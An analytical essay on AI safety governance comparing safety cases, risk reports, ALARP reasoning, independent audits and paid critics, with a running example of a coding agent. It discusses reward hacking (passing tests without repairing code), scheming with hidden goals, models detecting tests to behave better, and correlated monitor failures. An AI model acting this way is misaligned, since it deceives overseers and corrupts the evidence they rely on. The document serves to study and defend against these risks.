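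Buhl and colleagues argue that a rule telling developers exactly how to test a model may soon be out of date, whereas requiring them to argue that the model is safe lets them use better methods as these appear. It also gives the work to the people who know the model best. They accept that detailed rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Their argument about flexibility is stronger than the appeal to other industries because it depends only on AI changing quickly.

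### Justifying a model only when it is finished

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) supports safety cases for AI but argues that AI researchers have left out much of the method. In safety engineering, people justify their decisions from the first design until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. In most AI safety cases, the argument is instead that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious danger.

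Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues reply that treating training and release separately splits up choices that affect each other. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly meet this criticism because they cover training environments. But the framework the company wrote for its legal duties applies to released models and, OpenAI says, only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

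#### Questions about the reward

Feakins and colleagues describe a standard sequence: identify the hazards, remove as many as possible, reduce the rest, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The coding team could apply this sequence to its reward before training.

The main hazard is that the agent learns to pass tests without repairing the code. The team would first ask whether it could remove the hazard by using a different reward, such as programmers' ratings of each repair. Ratings would be expensive, and the agent could also learn to fool the programmers. If the team kept the tests, it would try to make cheating less likely, for example by hiding some tests from the agent. It would also try to make cheating less harmful, perhaps by letting the agent suggest changes but not install them.

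Finally, a manager would accept the remaining risk and record why further precautions were not worth taking. The team would log when it found each hazard and what it did about it, so a reviewer could tell whether the team had identified cheating as a hazard before training or only afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers consider the dangers of a new architecture before anyone builds it. For example, one might make a model perform better by having it reason in a form that people cannot read. The testing stage would be a poor time to raise this danger, because the company would already have paid to build the model.

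Their main example, on weapons and deceptive models, is an outline, not a trial on a real system. They also describe good practice, which other industries do not always follow, as the late offshore design cases showed.

#### Applying the ALARP test to a catastrophe

Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI system had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite in an ordinary risk calculation. They suggest using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test instead.

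This does not solve the problem, because ALARP still depends on how much risk a precaution removes. Suppose an operator values each prevented death at £2 million, as in the fire wall example, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Cutting its probability by one in a million would be worth 8 billion × £2 million ÷ 1 million = £16 billion, while a cut of one in a billion would be worth £16 million. Nobody can tell from accident records which estimate is right, so ALARP could justify either a hugely expensive precaution or only a modest one.

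Other industries also have standards that set out what a safety case must show. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI mostly lacks these, so a developer can follow their sequence carefully and still not know how much evidence is enough.

### Risk reports against safety cases

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that if companies built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts, they would have less than a 20% chance of writing strong safety cases in time. By a strong case, he meant roughly one showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25%.

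A company would need to protect its models from the most capable state hackers and rule out scheming, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers'. Greenblatt thought that even with favourable evidence, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence about 13 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were not. He doubted that known methods could provide such evidence.

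Greenblatt also expected companies to carry on without a strong safety case, because waiting for one could take years and leave them far behind. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that even more researchers would have left without it. But OpenAI's pause was brief and followed an attack, whereas Greenblatt's forecast concerned a pause of years because nobody could prove a model safe.

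Greenblatt also objects that writing a safety case biases the writer. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns of putting researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Nancy Leveson made the same objection after the Nimrod disaster. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. Ideally, outsiders with no financial ties to the company would write the report while working inside it, and would say whether the company had removed anything important before publication.

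#### When the evidence is inconclusive

Greenblatt's essay includes the main counterargument, which is that AI companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. If the evidence is thin, a risk report may conclude that there is no compelling sign of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop.

How much this matters depends on how often the evidence is inconclusive, and Anthropic's experience suggests it could be often. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the employee who led the policy's rewrite, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections against misuse of its models because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised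 trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

When a system's safety is uncertain, a rule requiring a safety case would stop the developer, while a rule requiring only a risk report would let it continue. Choosing between the two therefore partly means deciding who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

The same account partly supports both sides. It credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their restrictions) for certain dangerous uses. Staff in many departments worked towards a standard they could reach. The next standard seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, which the company could not plausibly achieve without something like a pause of several years. Staff then felt "distortive pressures" on their assessment of risk. This is one insider's judgement, but it suggests a demanding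 standard motivates people most when they have a realistic way to meet it.

#### Whether the label matters

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is criticising bad safety cases. In their view, a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development and does not just confirm what its writers already believe. They add that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the Nimrod review's proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases".

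A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that a change of name would make researchers write more about extreme dangers. The British hospital teams wrote candidly about dangers in documents called safety cases, which supports this view.

Greenblatt is also less opposed to safety cases than he first appears. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and suggests that they could include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. In his view, they should also say when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe.

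Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) combines the two in another way. The company promises to publish risk reports and recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once models become dangerous enough. But it does not promise to meet this higher standard if its competitors do not.

### Risks without numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that AI companies' policies fell short of basic risk management in mature industries. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views in it are their own.

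In the policies examined, none of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable, or described how it would estimate that probability. They mostly listed dangers they could foresee and tested for those. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and dangers that nobody has thought of go untested.

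Anthropic's policy at the time required staff to make a compelling case that they had not missed any substantial threat. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues object that a poorly understood danger may still be large.

They contrast this with the oil industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into documented ones that a manager must accept or reduce. They also cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

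NASA's history also shows how misleading such numbers can be. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The programme lost two shuttles in its 135 flights. Publishing an estimate is most useful when people who disagree with it can publish their own.

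Companies have since rewritten several of these policies, but the criticism still has force, even for readers who do not share MIRI's view of extinction. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. That admission is honest, but it leaves readers unable to tell how strong a "strong argument" must be.

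### Difficulties that other industries also faced

AI developers and aircraft makers both have few serious failures to count. No manufacturer can fly the billions of hours needed to show that a catastrophic fault occurs less than once in a billion hours. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The coding team would therefore need about three million tasks without a serious failure to support a claim that the rate is less than one in a million. It could run that many trials far more cheaply than an aircraft maker could, but the result would mean little unless the tasks resembled real use.

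Aircraft engineers often reach very small failure probabilities by combining parts that fail independently. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000, both should fail on only one in 100 million. The coding team might use two AI monitors that each miss 1% of cheating. Together they would miss only one case in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but they could still miss one in 100 if they were similar models that miss the same cases. Very low failure probabilities are therefore harder to justify for AI than for aircraft, at least until developers can show that their safeguards fail independently.

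Rapid change in AI designs counts more against detailed rules than against safety cases, which suited Britain's varied early nuclear stations. A bigger difficulty for safety cases is that general-purpose models have no fixed use. An offshore safety case covers a particular installation, while the same AI model might repair billing software for one customer and give medical advice to another. A developer can make narrower claims, such as that the model is safe for repairs that a programmer reviews, but must then argue separately for each use.

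Anthropic's policy allows it to remove sensitive details, including details of its training methods, from the risk reports it publishes, so the public may be unable to judge those methods. Banks and aircraft makers also have trade secrets, but their regulators read confidential documents. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to give qualified outsiders access to confidential material, rather than to exempt AI companies from review.

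Anthropic says it will not commit to the strictest standards alone because of competition. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Precautions can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. But oil companies and aircraft makers also compete, and regulators make all the companies in each industry meet the same rules.

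Competition weakens voluntary frameworks much more than binding law. A government can keep a foreign model out of its market, much as aviation authorities can refuse a foreign aircraft. It has less control over how a foreign company trains its models or uses them internally.

Regulators in other fields have also lacked expertise. Government inspectors missed important weaknesses on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and the FAA did not understand MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Hiring is especially hard for AI regulators because AI companies pay so well, but governments can reduce the problem by spending more and sharing specialists. The lack of expertise is a practical obstacle and does not show that outside review is impossible.

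### Where the comparison is weakest

AI developers have no equivalent of the calculation that would have exposed the weakness of the Hyatt walkways. But older industries have also sometimes built things they did not fully understand. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 because of metal fatigue, although the manufacturer had tested a section of fuselage for it. That section lasted much longer than the aircraft did because earlier, harsher tests had strengthened it.

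Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure until the fuselage failed. OpenAI's guidelines call for a similar investigation after a model seriously misbehaves. Researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, and the company should publish what they learn. This could gradually give developers a better theory of their methods. For now, a lesson from one model may not apply to the next, whereas the causes of metal fatigue are the same from one aircraft to another.

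The most important difference is that an AI model, unlike an oil platform, may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected tests, and met emissions limits in the laboratory while exceeding them on the road, but people had written software to make that happen. A model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. In its policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always be able to argue convincingly against sabotage, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

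The problem gets worse if AI systems also do the research used to assess them. A dishonest model might then affect both its test results and their analysis. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation, including a careful check for manipulation.

This strengthens the case for asking about training methods as well as test results. Even if the finished agent behaves perfectly in tests, the coding team can show which reward it used and how often it found cheating. These records are harder for the agent to fake than test results, provided that people or trusted software keep them. They do not prove that the agent is safe, because nobody can reliably predict what it will learn from a reward.

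AI also changes much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the usual standard for aircraft software dates from 2011. Early aviation changed quickly too, but a manufacturer needed months or years to put a new design into wide use, whereas an AI developer can change a model for millions of users in a day.

Other industries often learned from accidents over decades. Collman and colleagues point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before the three-point seat belt. Car crashes in that period killed many people, but no single crash threatened civilisation. If the worst AI accidents could threaten civilisation, developers cannot rely on learning from them in the same way.

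### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They could see training processes and interview staff, so an auditor could ask the coding team why it chose its reward, then check the answer against the agent's records.

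The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe the first as the best of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, which requires more access and a broader look at the company, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

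This would stop a company from presenting a brief check as a thorough one. It also addresses the pace of change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. If the coding team changed its reward, for example, the auditor's conclusion about cheating would lapse. Automated monitoring would look for such changes between full audits.

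Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Under their proposal, companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors, like the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. A company that pays its auditor can still put pressure on it, and Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

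Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits. Three of those organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are among the four that OpenAI chose as embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, can request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

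These arrangements make it harder for executives to control what outsiders conclude, though someone inside the company still has to act on it.

### Paid critics and written counter-arguments

A company can also pay someone to argue against its safety case. OpenAI does this with its dissent reports, but the critic is a colleague of the people whose work they criticise. Outside critics would have less to lose. Anthropic already pays outsiders who find ways to jailbreak its models, and a company could offer similar rewards for finding flaws in a safety argument.

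The company might pay a critic for each way of cheating that the coding team had missed. This would give the critic a financial reason to find problems, balancing the team's reason to overlook them. Critics might report trivial flaws for the money, so the company should pay much more for a flaw that would change the decision. Someone outside the team would have to judge which flaws qualify.

Written counter-arguments take less work. The team or its critic writes down the best reason to doubt each claim, next to the claim itself, and what evidence would help settle the matter.

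| Claim | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cheats on fewer than 2% of tasks | It may recognise test tasks and behave better on them | Records of its work on real software |
| The environments contain no leaked solutions | The team searched only for kinds of leak it knew about | A search by an outsider paid for each new kind |
| Reviewers catch most bad repairs | They may trust the agent too much or be in a hurry | The share they catch when someone secretly inserts bad repairs |

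Counter-arguments can also reveal a missing step in the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template that cited evidence for the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Asking why the evidence might not support the claim would have exposed the gap.

A team that writes its own counter-arguments may choose ones that are easy to answer, so a critic should write at least some of them. The people deciding whether to train the agent should see any counter-arguments the team could not answer.
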